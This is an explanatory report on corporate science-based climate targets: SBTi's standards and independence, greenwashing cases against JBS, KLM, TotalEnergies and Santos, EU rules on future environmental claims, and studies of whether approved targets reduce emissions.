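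Version 2.0 kept carbon credits out of targets. Credits earn a company only the separate recognition for climate spending beyond its own cuts. That recognition has some value for sellers, and when SBTi consulted on a late draft, a credit developer welcomed the draft's formal recognition of credits (Keith (2025), in *The Climate Trust Open Letter to SBTi*). Some other certificates, such as those for low-carbon steel, can count as actions towards a Scope 3 target under certain conditions. The board's statement had covered all environmental certificates, so the board eventually got part of what it had announced. It did so only after the research and two public consultations that the staff had demanded.

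### The oil and gas standard

Oil and gas companies have put pressure on SBTi by leaving an expert group that was helping it draft a standard for their industry. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Shell and other energy companies had left after a draft ruled out developing new oil and gas fields. SBTi paused the work, citing limited capacity, and denied that the industry had caused the delay.

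The standard has made little visible progress since then. SBTi does not plan to start scoping it, which comes before drafting, until 2027, so a finished standard is probably years away.

The delay is hard to interpret. SBTi earns no validation fees from oil producers while it excludes them, so if it cared only about fees, it would have written an easy standard and started charging. But the delay also spares producers a published rule against new fields, which investors could have used to judge them whether or not they joined. SBTi may also really have lacked the staff, since it was rewriting its main standard at the time.

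### Investigations by American states

Conservative politicians in the United States object to the checkers for nearly the opposite reason. In July 2025 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sent subpoenas to SBTi and CDP. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Investigation into Climate Cartel*, his office accuses them of coercing companies into disclosing private data and paying for access. According to The Capitolist, a Florida news site, the questions under investigation include whether the two bodies sold better scores, misrepresented environmental data to investors, or coordinated with financial institutions in ways that broke competition law.

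Uthmeier also described a "profit-driven feedback loop" in which SBTi sells a validation and then sends the company to CDP to report its progress, according to Ballotpedia's *Florida attorney general launches investigation of climate groups*. The two bodies did have financial ties. CDP helped found SBTi and used to collect its fees, and it still owes SBTi instalments of the transfer. It can also appoint an SBTi trustee, although that seat was empty in March 2025. CDP's scoring also gives companies that want an A a reason to buy a validation from SBTi.

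None of this shows that either body sells scores. Florida would need evidence that companies that pay more get better grades for the same answers. CDP has the data to test this and could let an outside auditor compare the grades of paying members with those of similar companies that pay only the basic fee. The charge of coercion looks weaker. Neither body can legally compel a company to take part, and the pressure on companies comes mostly from their own customers and investors.

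SBTi's published response to the accusation that it favours paying companies is that their money has no influence on decisions about targets. CDP warns that its grades don't measure absolute environmental performance. This partly answers the claim that it misleads investors, at least for those who read the warning.

The pressure has spread beyond Florida. Crowell & Moring's *The Climate Cartel* (2025) reports that the attorneys general of 23 Republican-led states wrote to SBTi about its climate work on 8 August 2025. In April 2026 Uthmeier's office subpoenaed another organisation, the Environmental Law Institute, again using the phrase "Climate Cartel" (Florida Attorney General's Office). The investigation of SBTi and CDP appears unresolved. Answering a subpoena takes money and lawyers' time, even though a subpoena is not a finding that anyone broke the law, and companies may hesitate to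 join a scheme that 23 states are questioning.

Relaxing its rules would probably help SBTi here no more than it helped the Net-Zero Banking Alliance.

### Did the standard bend, or did it adapt?

Version 2.0 is more flexible than Version 1 in several ways, including the choice of Scope 3 targets and the best-efforts basis. SBTi may have given way to the companies it judges, since they pay its fees and industry sent in most of the responses to its consultations. It may also have adapted so that more companies would stay and cut their emissions.

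SBTi's own list of risks shows that it worried about both losing companies and keeping companies that do nothing, and these worries call for different rules. The first entry is the challenge of "maintaining market presence", and one planned response is a task force to resolve problems that make the standards hard to adopt. The list also includes the risk that companies with validated targets won't cut their emissions as promised.

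Some of SBTi's decisions count against the first reading. It refused to let credits count towards targets, although the Bezos Earth Fund, by then a former donor, had backed wider use of them. It also added an audit of base-year emissions for larger companies, which costs them money. Bloomberg reported that SBTi removed Amazon, a past donor, from its list of companies taking action. The Amazon removal is weaker evidence, because SBTi removes companies for missing a deadline and doesn't have to judge their conduct.

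Both readings predict looser rules, so they are hard to tell apart, but they differ on which companies would benefit. If SBTi adapted, the main users of the flexible options should be companies that had stayed out or left, such as those that lost their net-zero commitments in 2024. If it bent, many users will be long-standing members replacing a stricter target with an easier one. Companies can choose between the two versions until January 2028, so researchers could calculate what Version 1 would have required of each company that picks Version 2.0.

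They would then need to add up the emissions cuts. Suppose 100 companies of equal size would each cut 50,000 tonnes under a strict rule, or 5 million in total. If a looser rule lowers the cut to 40,000 tonnes each, SBTi needs 125 companies to reach the same total. The 25 newcomers must also make cuts they wouldn't have made anyway, which is the hardest part to establish.

SBTi could publish other evidence about its independence, such as how often it rejects targets and whether it approves those of large customers or past donors more readily. It could also show which submissions led to each change in the standard, which would answer one of the main criticisms from McGivern and colleagues. The minimum progress criteria will be a harder test of its independence, because SBTi will have to decide how many paying companies it is willing to fail.

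Kaya Axelsson, one of the Oxford reviewers, had also signed a letter against the board's 2024 statement. She told The Guardian that governments should ultimately do this work, since special interests can capture a voluntary body and companies can reject it when targets become difficult. Governments face lobbying too, and Florida's investigation shows how far their aims can differ from SBTi's. But a company can't leave a regulator's jurisdiction as easily as it can leave SBTi.

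## What happens when a pledge is challenged as greenwashing?

Ashby's promise of a 42% cut is voluntary, and SBTi may let the company stay in the scheme even if it falls short. The promise becomes legally risky once Ashby prints it on its kettle boxes, because laws against misleading advertising also cover voluntary statements. If Ashby repeats the promise in its annual report, laws against misleading investors can apply as well. Leaving SBTi wouldn't exempt Ashby from these laws while it sells kettles or shares.

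Greenwashing cases are mostly about a company's statements rather than its emissions. A court asks how the audience would have understood a statement and whether the company had good grounds for it at the time, so a company can lose a case long before its target year.

### JBS and its commitment letter

The meat producer JBS announced in March 2021 that it would reach net zero by 2040. The next month, its full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* promised "Bacon, chicken wings and steak with net zero emissions. It's possible." IATP, a farm policy institute, complained to the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's own watchdog, which can recommend changes but can't order them. Seventeen years before the deadline, the division's ruling, *JBS USA Holdings, Inc* (2023), went against JBS on five claims.

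JBS argued that its claims were aspirations. The division accepted that people know aspirations can fail, but held that a goal with a date and a measurable result leads them to expect a plan. JBS had hired the consultancy Carbon Trust to measure its footprint and draw up targets, issued a $1 billion bond linked to its climate goals and paid for university research. The division called this a significant preliminary investment, but found no plan that JBS was already carrying out. It contrasted JBS with the paper maker Georgia-Pacific, which could advertise a goal of planting two million trees by the end of 2021 because it had shown the division its operational plans.

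Part of the division's reasoning could discourage openness. JBS's website listed specific goals, including a 30% cut in Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 2030, and the division reasoned that this detail would lead readers to believe JBS had a plan. It might have objected less to a vaguer website. But the detail would have helped JBS if the company had done the work to support it, as Georgia-Pacific had.

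JBS also advertised that "the SBTi recognized the Net Zero Commitment of JBS". At that point JBS had signed SBTi's commitment letter but had no validated target. The National Advertising Division found the sentence literally true but recommended dropping it because readers would think SBTi had reviewed and approved JBS's strategy. JBS replied that it had used the exact language SBTi provided. If so, SBTi's own wording helped blur the difference between committing to set a target and having one validated.

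JBS appealed to the National Advertising Review Board. It cited the millions of dollars it had spent and the date it had set for sending SBTi a detailed roadmap, according to Kelley Drye's *NARB Agrees Advertiser Can't Support Aspirational Net Zero Claims*. The board backed the National Advertising Division in May 2023. Manatt's *National Advertising Review Board Recommends That JBS Discontinue Net Zero Claims* explains that JBS could still call leading change and reaching net zero "a challenge" if it dropped the next sentence, "Anything less is not an option."

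FoodNavigator-USA's *JBS pulls 'aspirational' net zero claims as confusion about environmental claims mounts* (2023) reported that JBS agreed to follow the recommendations after losing the appeal. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, later alleged that it had not done so, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Advertising Aspirations for Reducing Environmental Impact*. She sued JBS's American subsidiary in February 2024. Her office said that JBS had never calculated its total emissions or worked out whether its goal was feasible, and was planning to produce more meat (Kelley Drye's *JBS Settles NY AG Greenwashing Suit for $1.1 Million*). She also objected that JBS had not fully accounted for its Scope 3 emissions, which IATP had estimated at 90–97% of the total.

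A New York court dismissed the suit in January 2025 but let James file an amended complaint. Her office sent JBS a subpoena the following month, according to Just Food. The two sides settled in November without a court deciding whether the pledge had misled anyone.

Under the settlement, JBS pays $1.1 million to help New York farmers cut emissions, about 0.1% of the value of its climate-linked bond. It must also file compliance reports for three years (WLJ's *JBS settles for $1.1M over greenwashing* (2025)). The trade news site Food Dive reports that JBS must call net zero by 2040 a "goal", not a "commitment" or a "pledge", and that its website now uses "ambition". JBS can therefore keep its 2040 date without promising to meet it. The campaign group Mighty Earth had filed a separate greenwashing suit against JBS a month before the settlement.

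### KLM had a validated target

Unlike JBS, the Dutch airline KLM had targets that SBTi had validated. The Amsterdam District Court (2024) recorded this, along with KLM's plan to buy newer aircraft, use more sustainable fuel and operate more efficiently. But on 20 March 2024 it ruled for the campaign group Fossielvrij, which had sued KLM over its advertising.

The court found 15 advertisements misleading, according to the law firm Peters & Peters. Some concerned carbon offsets, and others concerned KLM's own future. ClientEarth (2024), an environmental law group that supported the claimants, reports that the court objected to KLM's claim to be committed to the Paris climate goals and found that it had painted "too rosy a picture" of how feasible its targets were. Validation by SBTi would have been a weak defence on feasibility, since SBTi leaves it to others to judge whether a company can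 reach its target.

The ruling had few consequences for KLM beyond damage to its reputation. Fossielvrij had asked for warning texts on advertisements and correction notices to customers. The court ordered neither, since KLM had already stopped running the advertisements. It also declined to ban similar statements in future because a ban might chill KLM's freedom of expression, but it warned that future claims about cutting emissions must be honest and substantiated.

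### TotalEnergies and the three web pages

When the oil company Total renamed itself TotalEnergies in 2021, it announced an ambition to become carbon neutral by 2050, "together with society", and to be a major player in the energy transition. Greenpeace France and two other groups sued the company in March 2022. They argued that 44 of its communications about carbon neutrality, fossil gas and biofuels were misleading. The Judicial Court of Paris (2025) ruled on 23 October 2025 that three of the communications broke French consumer law.

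The court dismissed most of the others without deciding whether they were true. French law on misleading commercial practices, which follows an EU directive from 2005, covers only communications directly connected with selling something to consumers. Of the 30 communications on carbon neutrality, 18 didn't contain the disputed phrases, and the court classed nine more as company news. The remaining three appeared on the website where TotalEnergies sells gas and electricity to French households. One was on a page headed "The 5 good reasons to choose us", so the climate ambition served as a sales argument.

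TotalEnergies defended the three pages on several grounds, including that "ambition" expresses a hope and commits it to nothing. The court answered that the two words mean the same thing to a consumer, which suggests JBS's new wording would give it little protection in France. TotalEnergies also argued that carbon neutrality has no single definition for companies. But the company had tied its campaign to the Paris Agreement, so the court held it to the agreement's meaning, a worldwide balance between emissions and removals.

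TotalEnergies' last argument was that it followed its own realistic path, which independent third parties had validated. The judges did not test that path, saying this was not their job. They rejected this argument because TotalEnergies had not told customers that its path included further investment in oil and gas, contrary to scientific recommendations in line with the Paris Agreement. Customers could therefore believe that buying its energy helped bring about a low-carbon economy.

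Neither SBTi nor CDP appears in the judgment. SBTi could hardly have helped TotalEnergies, since it doesn't validate targets for oil and gas producers. Its standard is therefore no help with some of the companies that campaigners most want to sue.

The court ordered TotalEnergies to take down the one page that was still online and to display a link to the ruling on its sales website for 180 days. TotalEnergies would owe €10,000 for each day it was late in doing either. The company also had to pay €8,000 to each of the three groups and €15,000 towards their legal costs, or €39,000 in all. The court refused the groups' request for a compulsory climate warning on future advertising.

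Both sides saw the ruling as a partial win. Jones Day's *Paris Judicial Court Dismisses Most of NGOs' Claims Against TotalEnergies* (2025), written by the company's lawyers, stresses the 41 communications that survived the challenge. Columbia Law School's *Greenwashing on Trial* (2025) stresses that the ruling was the first to find a big oil and gas producer liable for misleading the public about its climate strategy, and reports that TotalEnergies said it would not appeal.

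### Santos won with an audience of investors

Santos, an Australian gas producer, had promised to cut its Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 26–30% by 2030 and bring them to net zero by 2040. The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR), a shareholder advocacy group, sued it in August 2021 over an investor presentation, an annual report and a climate report. ACCR said Santos's "Net Zero Roadmap" left out the emissions from producing hydrogen and from future exploration, and relied on speculative carbon capture. It also objected to Santos describing natural gas with phrases such as "clean energy".

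The Federal Court dismissed every claim on 17 February 2026 and ordered ACCR to pay Santos's costs. Turnbull, Button and colleagues (2026), in *ACCR v Santos*, explain that the result depended on how Justice Markovic described the audience. She described it as a varied group of investors with some interest in climate change but no scientific training. She found that these investors would take "clean" to mean cleaner than other fuels, and would know that a plan stretching to 2040 depends on markets and regulations outside Santos's control.

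Under Australian law, a statement about the future counts as misleading if the company had no reasonable grounds for it. Santos passed this test with fairly modest evidence, including preliminary research on the possible size of the hydrogen market. The judge held that readers would not expect a roadmap to rest on detailed economic analysis. She also considered the several years of governance and expert advice behind the targets. The detailed account by Turnbull and colleagues includes no verdict from SBTi, CDP or a tracker. Both sides relied on expert witnesses, and the court looked critically at parts of ACCR's expert evidence, including some experts' comments on social media.

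Critics think the court required too little of the company. Drilled, a climate news outlet, reports that ACCR had evidence that the chief executive told staff to alter emissions data outside the company's usual process, in a way that made future emissions look better. ACCR argues that the ruling makes investors more responsible for finding the assumptions behind a claim. ACCR appealed in March 2026, and no decision has been reported. If the ruling stands, companies will have more freedom to make climate claims in Australian investor documents than TotalEnergies had on a French sales page.

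Judges expect investors to know more than shoppers, which explains part of the difference in outcomes, but the cases also arose under different laws. The Paris court never ruled on whether TotalEnergies' investor reports were misleading, because they fell outside the consumer law that the campaigners had used.

### What the EU asks of claims about the future

Directive 2024/825, on empowering consumers for the green transition, applies in the EU from 27 September 2026. It amends the 2005 directive behind the TotalEnergies case. The Judicial Court of Paris quoted the new directive at length about 11 months before its application date, and reasoned that judges should avoid reading existing law in a way that would undermine the new rules.

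A company that advertises its future environmental performance now needs clear, objective, public and verifiable commitments, and a detailed and realistic plan for meeting them. An independent expert must check the plan regularly and make the findings available to consumers. If Ashby printed "42% less carbon from our operations by 2030" on boxes sold in France, its July 2026 validation under Version 1 of SBTi's standard would meet only some of these requirements.

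| What the directive requires | What Ashby has from SBTi | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A clear and public commitment | A validated target on the dashboard | Probably nothing |
| A detailed, realistic plan with measurable, dated targets | The target and its date | The steps, such as when it will replace its furnaces |
| Other elements needed to deliver the plan, such as resources | Nothing | A budget for the furnaces |
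| Regular checks by an independent expert | A review of the target after five years | Checks on the plan itself |
| Findings that consumers can see | The target's status | The expert's conclusions |

Version 2.0 would close some of these gaps, since it requires a transition plan and, for larger companies, an audited progress report at the end of the cycle. But SBTi's examiners confirm only that the plan contains the required elements, while the directive requires the plan to be realistic. Courts may also have to decide whether one progress check in five years counts as regular. A company that relies on SBTi's approval alone would be taking a considerable risk.

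Courts will judge claims about future performance case by case. The EU is adding two other kinds of claim to its list of prohibited practices, as Columbia Law School explains. One is a generic environmental claim not backed by recognised excellent performance, so Ashby couldn't just call its kettle "green". The other is a claim based on offsetting instead of the product's own life cycle, so Ashby couldn't use carbon credits to justify calling its kettle "carbon neutral".

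The directive covers only commercial communications to consumers, and its definition of an environmental claim excludes statements that the law requires a company to make. The 2005 directive it amends also leaves out material meant mainly for investors, such as annual reports. Ashby could therefore describe the same target in its annual report without meeting these conditions, though securities law would still apply.

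The Green Claims Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2023, would go further and require companies to have their environmental claims verified before using them. Negotiations stalled in June 2025, when the Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal. In December 2025 Columbia Law School described its future as uncertain. The rules in Directive 2024/825 don't depend on the proposal.

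### Do lawsuits make companies go quiet?

Companies and their lawyers often object that liability leads to "greenhushing", in which a company keeps its climate target but stops talking about it. The law firm Katten raises this concern in *Kattwalk and Kattison Avenue* (2026) and argues that the market should reward honest and verifiable progress. The Amsterdam court took a similar concern seriously when it refused to restrict KLM's future statements.

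The cases offer some evidence that companies respond to greenwashing challenges by withdrawing or weakening their claims. TotalEnergies told the Paris court that it had deleted a large majority of the 44 disputed messages from its websites after it was sued, although the court later found only three of them unlawful. A cautious company might well delete accurate statements along with doubtful ones. JBS kept its target but now describes it in weaker terms.

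These examples come from companies that had already been sued, so they reveal little about the thousands that haven't been. Broader figures show no general decline in disclosure. The Net Zero Tracker's count of large companies with public net-zero targets barely changed between 2025 and 2026, and a larger share of them had published plans. SBTi's count of companies with validated targets kept growing. If fear of lawsuits were making companies hide their targets on a large scale, these numbers should have fallen.

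They can't settle the matter, because the Tracker's volunteers read reports and websites, and a company could remove every climate claim from its packaging without changing its report. Companies may also keep quiet for reasons other than lawsuits. An American company may worry more about the state officials investigating SBTi and CDP than about a consumer group.

When companies say less about their pledges, the harm depends on what they stop publishing. Shoppers lose little when a meat company stops advertising net-zero products that it has no plan to produce. But if companies stopped publishing base years and interim targets, trackers would have no other information to work from. So far the rulings against companies have mainly concerned advertising, and they still allow narrower claims. The National Advertising Division expressly allowed JBS to make accurate claims about its research and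 its dealings with SBTi.

Governments can also protect the more useful kind of disclosure by making it compulsory. Australia began phasing in mandatory climate reports in 2025 and reduced companies' liability for them during the first three years. Turnbull and colleagues report that ordinary liability returns for financial years starting after 31 December 2027. This gives companies time to learn while preventing them from avoiding lawsuits by publishing nothing.

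The EU's verification rule will test the objection better, because it adds a cost even for honest companies. Ashby could pay an expert to check its plan, or it could take the 42% target off its boxes and leave it in its annual report. Changing the boxes would be cheaper and need not change Ashby's emissions. A supermarket's buyer could still find the target on SBTi's dashboard, but someone choosing a kettle in the shop probably wouldn't look there.

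## Did companies with approved targets cut emissions more than others?

Companies with science-based targets have generally cut their emissions faster than other companies. It is less clear that the targets were the reason, because companies that already managed their emissions well were more likely to set one. Most researchers who have tried to separate the two explanations find that the targets had a small effect, a slow one, or none they could detect.

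### The selection problem

Suppose that over five years companies with approved targets cut their emissions by 15%, while companies without targets cut theirs by 10%. The targets may not explain the five-point difference, because companies choose whether to set one, and the choice is easier for a company whose emissions are already falling. Economists call this selection, and it means emissions in the two groups may have been following different trends from the start.

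The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much each group changed instead of how much it emits:

effect = adopters' change − others' change = (−15) − (−10) = −5 points

The subtraction cancels differences that stay constant, so it doesn't matter if adopters were cleaner to begin with. But the method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the targets. Suppose that before the targets, adopters were already cutting emissions by three points a year and the others by two. If both groups continued at those rates, adopters would pull ahead by five points over five years, which is the whole gap. The formula would count those five points as the effect of the targets, even though the targets had achieved nothing.

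Researchers therefore check whether the gap was already opening before companies adopted targets. Many also match each adopter with a company of similar size, industry and emissions. Matching can account only for recorded characteristics. If Ashby's new chief executive cares about the climate, she may both replace the furnaces and apply to SBTi, but researchers can't match on her views because no database records them.

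Preparation causes the opposite error, making the target's effect look too small. Ashby signed its commitment letter in March 2024 and got its approval in July 2026. If it replaced its vans in 2025 to get ready for the target, a study that measures the target's effect from the approval date would treat the resulting emissions cuts as part of an earlier trend.

### Who sets a target?

There is good evidence of selection, in that companies with higher direct emissions were less likely to commit to targets. Bolton and Kacperczyk (2021), in *Firm Commitments*, combined emissions data on 17,385 listed companies with records of targets reported to CDP or registered with SBTi. After allowing for industry and size, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in Scope 1 (direct) emissions went with a 25% lower likelihood of reporting a target to CDP and a 20% lower likelihood of joining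 SBTi.

Sun, Jia and Oliva (2025), in *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance*, found a similar pattern. Companies with SBTi-approved targets were larger and more profitable, had better environmental ratings, and emitted less than others of their size. Sun and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Giesekam and co-authors, which found that companies had met many science-based targets within a year of approval. A company that met its target that quickly was probably already close to meeting it when it applied.

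Some approved targets count emissions cuts that companies made before the approval. In 2015 Pfizer had two approved targets, one measured from 2012 and the other from 2000. Under the second, Pfizer promised a 60% cut by 2050, so 15 of the target's 50 years had passed before SBTi approved it. Any cuts Pfizer made in those years count towards the target, even though the target can't have caused them.

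### An early drop that didn't last

Bolton and Kacperczyk compared each committed company with one from the same industry and of similar market value, using data from 2005 to 2019. They looked only at Scope 1 emissions. Their data included 1,957 companies that had reported a target to CDP and 455 that had joined SBTi. Some of the SBTi companies had only promised to set a target, so the results don't isolate companies with approved targets.

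One year ahead, companies with CDP targets emitted about 14% less than the comparison predicted, and SBTi companies about 6% less. The 95% range for the SBTi companies runs from almost no difference to 12% less. Three years ahead, the advantage had disappeared in both groups, and estimated emissions were slightly higher than predicted.

A target is unlikely to have caused a 14% drop within a year or so, because companies need time to order furnaces and renegotiate energy contracts. More likely, some companies committed when they already had cuts under way, such as a plant closure. The three-year result is also weak evidence, because SBTi had existed for only about five years when the data ended and few of its members had a long enough record.

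The estimates also depend on the method. When Bolton and Kacperczyk compared each company with its own past emissions, the one-year differences shrank to 1.5% for CDP and 3% for SBTi, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

The CDP figures cover companies that told CDP about a target. They don't measure the effect of answering CDP's questionnaire, which a company can do without having a target. To isolate that effect, researchers could compare companies just large enough for investors to ask them for data with slightly smaller companies that investors didn't ask.

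### Cuts after several years

Sun and colleagues followed 754 companies in 43 countries between 2011 and 2021. Half had an SBTi-approved target, and the other half were matched to them on revenue, workforce, profit margin, environmental rating and emissions. Over the whole period after approval, adopters' combined Scope 1 and 2 emissions were about 8.5% lower than expected from the comparison group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

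The average hides a pattern over time. Converted into percentages, their estimates for each year look like this:

| Years after approval | Estimated difference in emissions | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3% | −10% to +3% |
| 1 | −3% | −11% to +5% |
| 2 | −9% | −20% to +4% |
| 3 | −13% | −27% to +3% |
| 4 | −25% | −43% to 0% |
| 5 | −52% | −70% to −24% |

Only the last row clearly excludes zero, and it rests on six companies that got approval in 2016. A single power station sale could move an average of six companies a lot. These six were also among SBTi's earliest members and may have been unusually keen. Most of the adopters got approval in 2020 or 2021, so they contribute only to the top rows.

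When Sun and colleagues used a stricter matching method, which left 172 adopters, the average difference was about 9% and passed the threshold. The two estimates are nearly identical, so they don't conflict on whether targets work, even though only one passed the threshold. Both are consistent with anything from a negligible effect to a fairly large one.

*The role of science-based targets on carbon mitigation* (Li, Peng and Zhang, 2025) concludes more confidently that adopting a science-based target leads to significant cuts, though only after several years, and doesn't reduce profits. The delay fits the way companies invest. If Ashby's furnaces last 20 years and it replaces them when they wear out, a target approved in 2026 might not affect its gas use until 2029.

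These results seem to contradict those of Bolton and Kacperczyk, who found cuts early and none later. The studies may conflict partly because they count from different dates. A company can take 24 months to submit a target after committing to one, so three years after the commitment may be only one year after approval, when Sun and colleagues also find very little reduction. This doesn't explain the early cuts, which might be due to selection.

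Both studies found signs that lower emitters respond more to targets. Among the companies Sun and colleagues studied, those in the lowest-emitting fifth or quarter of their industry cut emissions more after adopting a target than the rest did. The highest emitters showed no such improvement. This finding is fairly fragile, because the difference was no longer significant in the main sample when the cleanest companies were defined more narrowly.

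If this is right, it matters a great deal, because a scheme could get most of its members to cut emissions and still do little for the climate if the largest emitters stayed out or made no cuts. A 10% cut at a company that emits 50,000 tonnes saves 5,000 tonnes, while a 1% cut at one that emits 10 million saves 100,000.

### Two more favourable results

In 2021, Freiberg, Grewal and Serafeim studied companies that already had carbon targets. According to Sun and colleagues, they found that companies with a record of setting and meeting ambitious targets were more likely to adopt a science-based one. After adopting one, companies set harder targets and invested more in carbon projects.

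SBTi's *The impact of setting science-based targets on businesses* reports, from the same research, that companies with science-based targets at first spent 60–64% more a year on climate initiatives. The researchers estimated that these initiatives would later save 17–19% in emissions and 22–33% in costs each year. The spending is useful evidence because companies don't usually budget for promises they don't intend to keep. The savings are weaker evidence because they are projections, and a company's total emissions can still rise if a new factory adds more than a project saves.

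Coqueret, Giroux and Qiu (2026), in *The anatomy of decarbonizing firms*, report causal evidence that adopting science-based targets leads companies to cut emissions. They also find that a company's past emissions are by far the best predictor of its future ones. A target may therefore change a company's path somewhat, but last year's emissions are probably a better guide to its future emissions than its status on SBTi's dashboard.

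### Do net-zero targets work faster?

A net-zero target for 2050 gives a company much more time to delay than a near-term target does. *Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) tested whether companies change anything in the first few years after announcing a net-zero target. It counted any public net-zero target, whether or not SBTi had approved it. In its sample of 1,972 large companies, mostly in high-emitting industries, the number with a net-zero target rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024.

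The sample is a strength of the study because the companies didn't volunteer for it. The Transition Pathway Initiative, an investor-led group, picks them for their emissions and market value, so the sample includes many heavy emitters that never joined SBTi or CDP. Dietz and Hastreiter then matched adopters with similar companies that had not yet adopted. This left 906 companies, whose emissions they followed from 2015 to 2023.

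Before adoption, the two groups were on similar paths. Afterwards, adopters' emissions were generally a little lower than expected, especially two to three years on, but the uncertainty range always included zero difference. The decline was larger in a second dataset, which covers about 200 of the largest emitters and measures emissions per unit of physical output, such as a tonne of steel. However, that dataset was too small to match adopters with similar companies, and Dietz and Hastreiter noted in a January draft that its adopters already differed from the others three years before adopting.

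The draft also broke down the results by year of adoption. In the main dataset, only companies that announced their targets in 2020 showed a significant drop. They may have had more time to cut emissions, or they may have been more serious than companies that followed once net-zero targets had become normal. Testing several groups separately also makes it more likely that one will show a drop by chance. The abstract of the April version no longer includes the claim that the patterns are clearest among early adopters.

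Changes in management were easier to detect than changes in emissions. Companies that adopted net-zero targets improved on demanding practices, particularly in strategic planning, but they often began improving before they announced the target. On basic practices, such as reporting Scope 1 and 2 emissions, companies without net-zero targets were catching up. Dietz and Hastreiter conclude that a net-zero target is usually part of a gradual change already under way.

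The lack of a quick effect doesn't prove that these companies were insincere. A steelmaker might reasonably wait for a cheaper low-carbon furnace or for a government to settle its climate policy. An insincere company would also wait, so the two look the same for the first few years, and the delay harms the climate in both cases.

### Could targets have helped the companies without them?

Difference-in-differences misses any benefit that spreads to the comparison group. If Ashby's target pushes a competitor to replace its furnaces too, and both companies' emissions fall by the same amount, the estimated effect of the target is zero. SBTi has long hoped for this kind of influence, and Bolton and Kacperczyk found that companies were more likely to commit once a larger share of their industry had done so.

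In 2021, Bolton and Kacperczyk compared growth in total emissions from all the listed companies in their data with growth in commitments, and found only a weak relationship. The test used only seven yearly growth figures, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, but it gives little support to the idea that members were leading the rest of their industries to cut emissions. *Firm Commitments* (2025), the published version of the study, also concludes that the effect on companies' overall emissions was small.

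The comparison groups probably include many companies that set their own targets, which SBTi never reviewed. If so, some of these studies partly measure the effect of having an approved target rather than an unapproved one. This is a harder test for SBTi than a comparison with companies that had no targets, and it is more relevant to whether outside checking helps.

### Are the reported cuts real?

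These studies all largely take the emissions data as given, but the data can mislead in several ways. Renewable electricity certificates are perhaps the clearest example.

Companies can count Scope 2 emissions by two methods. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid, while the market-based method uses the emissions from the electricity the company has contracted for, including any certificates it has bought. If Ashby buys certificates for 70% of its electricity, it meets its 42% target for Scopes 1 and 2 by the market-based method. By the location-based method it still emits 50,000 tonnes, because its factory draws the same power from the same grid.

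Schüder et al. tested the two Scope 2 accounting methods separately. They studied 3,113 listed companies in Europe, North America and Asia between 2015 and 2024, and followed SBTi participants for up to four years. Participants improved on Scope 1 and market-based Scope 2 emissions, but showed no measurable improvement on location-based Scope 2 or Scope 3.

The split in Scope 2 is what one would expect if participants bought certificates or green power contracts without using less electricity. Some of those purchases may still have reduced emissions. A long-term contract that lets a developer build a wind farm does so, although the location-based figure would miss most of the reduction. But a cheap certificate from an old hydroelectric dam improves the market-based figure just as much, even though the dam would have run anyway. The Scope 2 total doesn't show which one a company bought.

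The Scope 1 result is more encouraging because electricity certificates don't affect it, but a company can still lower its Scope 1 emissions by outsourcing work, which moves them to Scope 3. NewClimate Institute's *Conceptualisation of frameworks for scope 3 emission targets* adds that mergers and changes in market share can distort a company's apparent progress. For example, a company's record can look better because it lost customers, or worse because it won them with a cleaner product.

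The lack of improvement in Scope 3 might mean that companies did nothing to cut these emissions, or that the data are too poor to show what they did. One common way to estimate emissions from suppliers is to multiply the money spent on a product by average emissions per euro. Suppose Ashby spends €10 million on steel and the average is 2 kilograms per euro, which gives 20,000 tonnes. If it switches to low-carbon steel that costs 20% more, the same method gives 24,000 tonnes, so its reported emissions rise even though its actual emissions fall.

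Sun and colleagues left Scope 3 out of their study for related reasons. They point out that a reported rise may only mean that a company has found new sources in its supply chain or changed its method. Leaving Scope 3 out was probably right, but their results therefore don't cover 90% of the emissions of a company like Ashby.

**Accounting choices.** A company's reported emissions can vary by roughly a factor of two depending on the choices it makes under flexible accounting rules, according to *The trillion-dollar question behind corporate net-zero pledges* (2026), a press release from IIASA, an international research institute in Austria. The same company can therefore look like a leader or a laggard. The researchers whose work it describes want each industry to have a common method for counting emissions, setting targets and tracking progress.

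A twofold range distorts comparisons between companies more than comparisons of one company's emissions over time, if they are measured the same way each year. Suppose one accountant puts Ashby's emissions at 350,000 tonnes and another at 700,000, both following the rules. A buyer who compares Ashby with a competitor could easily pick the wrong company. But if Ashby keeps the same method every year, a 20% cut shows up as 20% under either method, and difference-in-differences works with such changes. If Ashby switched from the higher method to the lower one, it could report a 50% cut without reducing its emissions.

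SBTi's rules on restating base years should catch such a change in method in a company's own progress report, but a database that researchers use may still combine old figures with new ones. Setting a target also gives a company a reason to recount its emissions, so adopters may change methods more often than others. A more careful count often finds more emissions, which would make targets look less effective than they are, so the bias could go either way.

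Bolton and Kacperczyk, and Dietz and Hastreiter in their main test, use data from Trucost, a commercial provider that fills gaps with model-based estimates when companies don't report. This keeps non-reporting companies in the sample, which is an advantage, but the estimates won't reflect a cut that one of them has just made by, for example, replacing its boilers. If companies without targets are less likely to report, the data will miss some of their real cuts, and companies with targets will look better by comparison.

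**Emissions per unit of revenue.** Some studies divide emissions by sales. If Ashby raised its prices by 20% and sold the same number of kettles, its emissions per euro would fall by 17%. Among the companies Dietz and Hastreiter studied, emissions per unit of revenue fell by about 25% on average between 2019 and 2023, while total emissions fell by about 7%. A company can truthfully report the larger reduction, but its effect on the climate depends on its total emissions.

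The choice of base year has a smaller effect. Bolton and Kacperczyk compared companies' chosen base years with the two years on either side and found that Scope 1 emissions were about 3% higher in the base year. This suggests that some companies choose a convenient base year, though 3% is small compared with a target of 42%. A high base year inflates a company's progress towards its target but has less effect on studies that use emissions from every year.

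### What SBTi's members say

SBTi asked 171 companies how their targets had affected them. All of them had held approved targets for more than two years, according to ESG Dive. Of these companies, 86% reported a positive effect on their pace of decarbonisation, and 90% said the target had raised their climate ambition.

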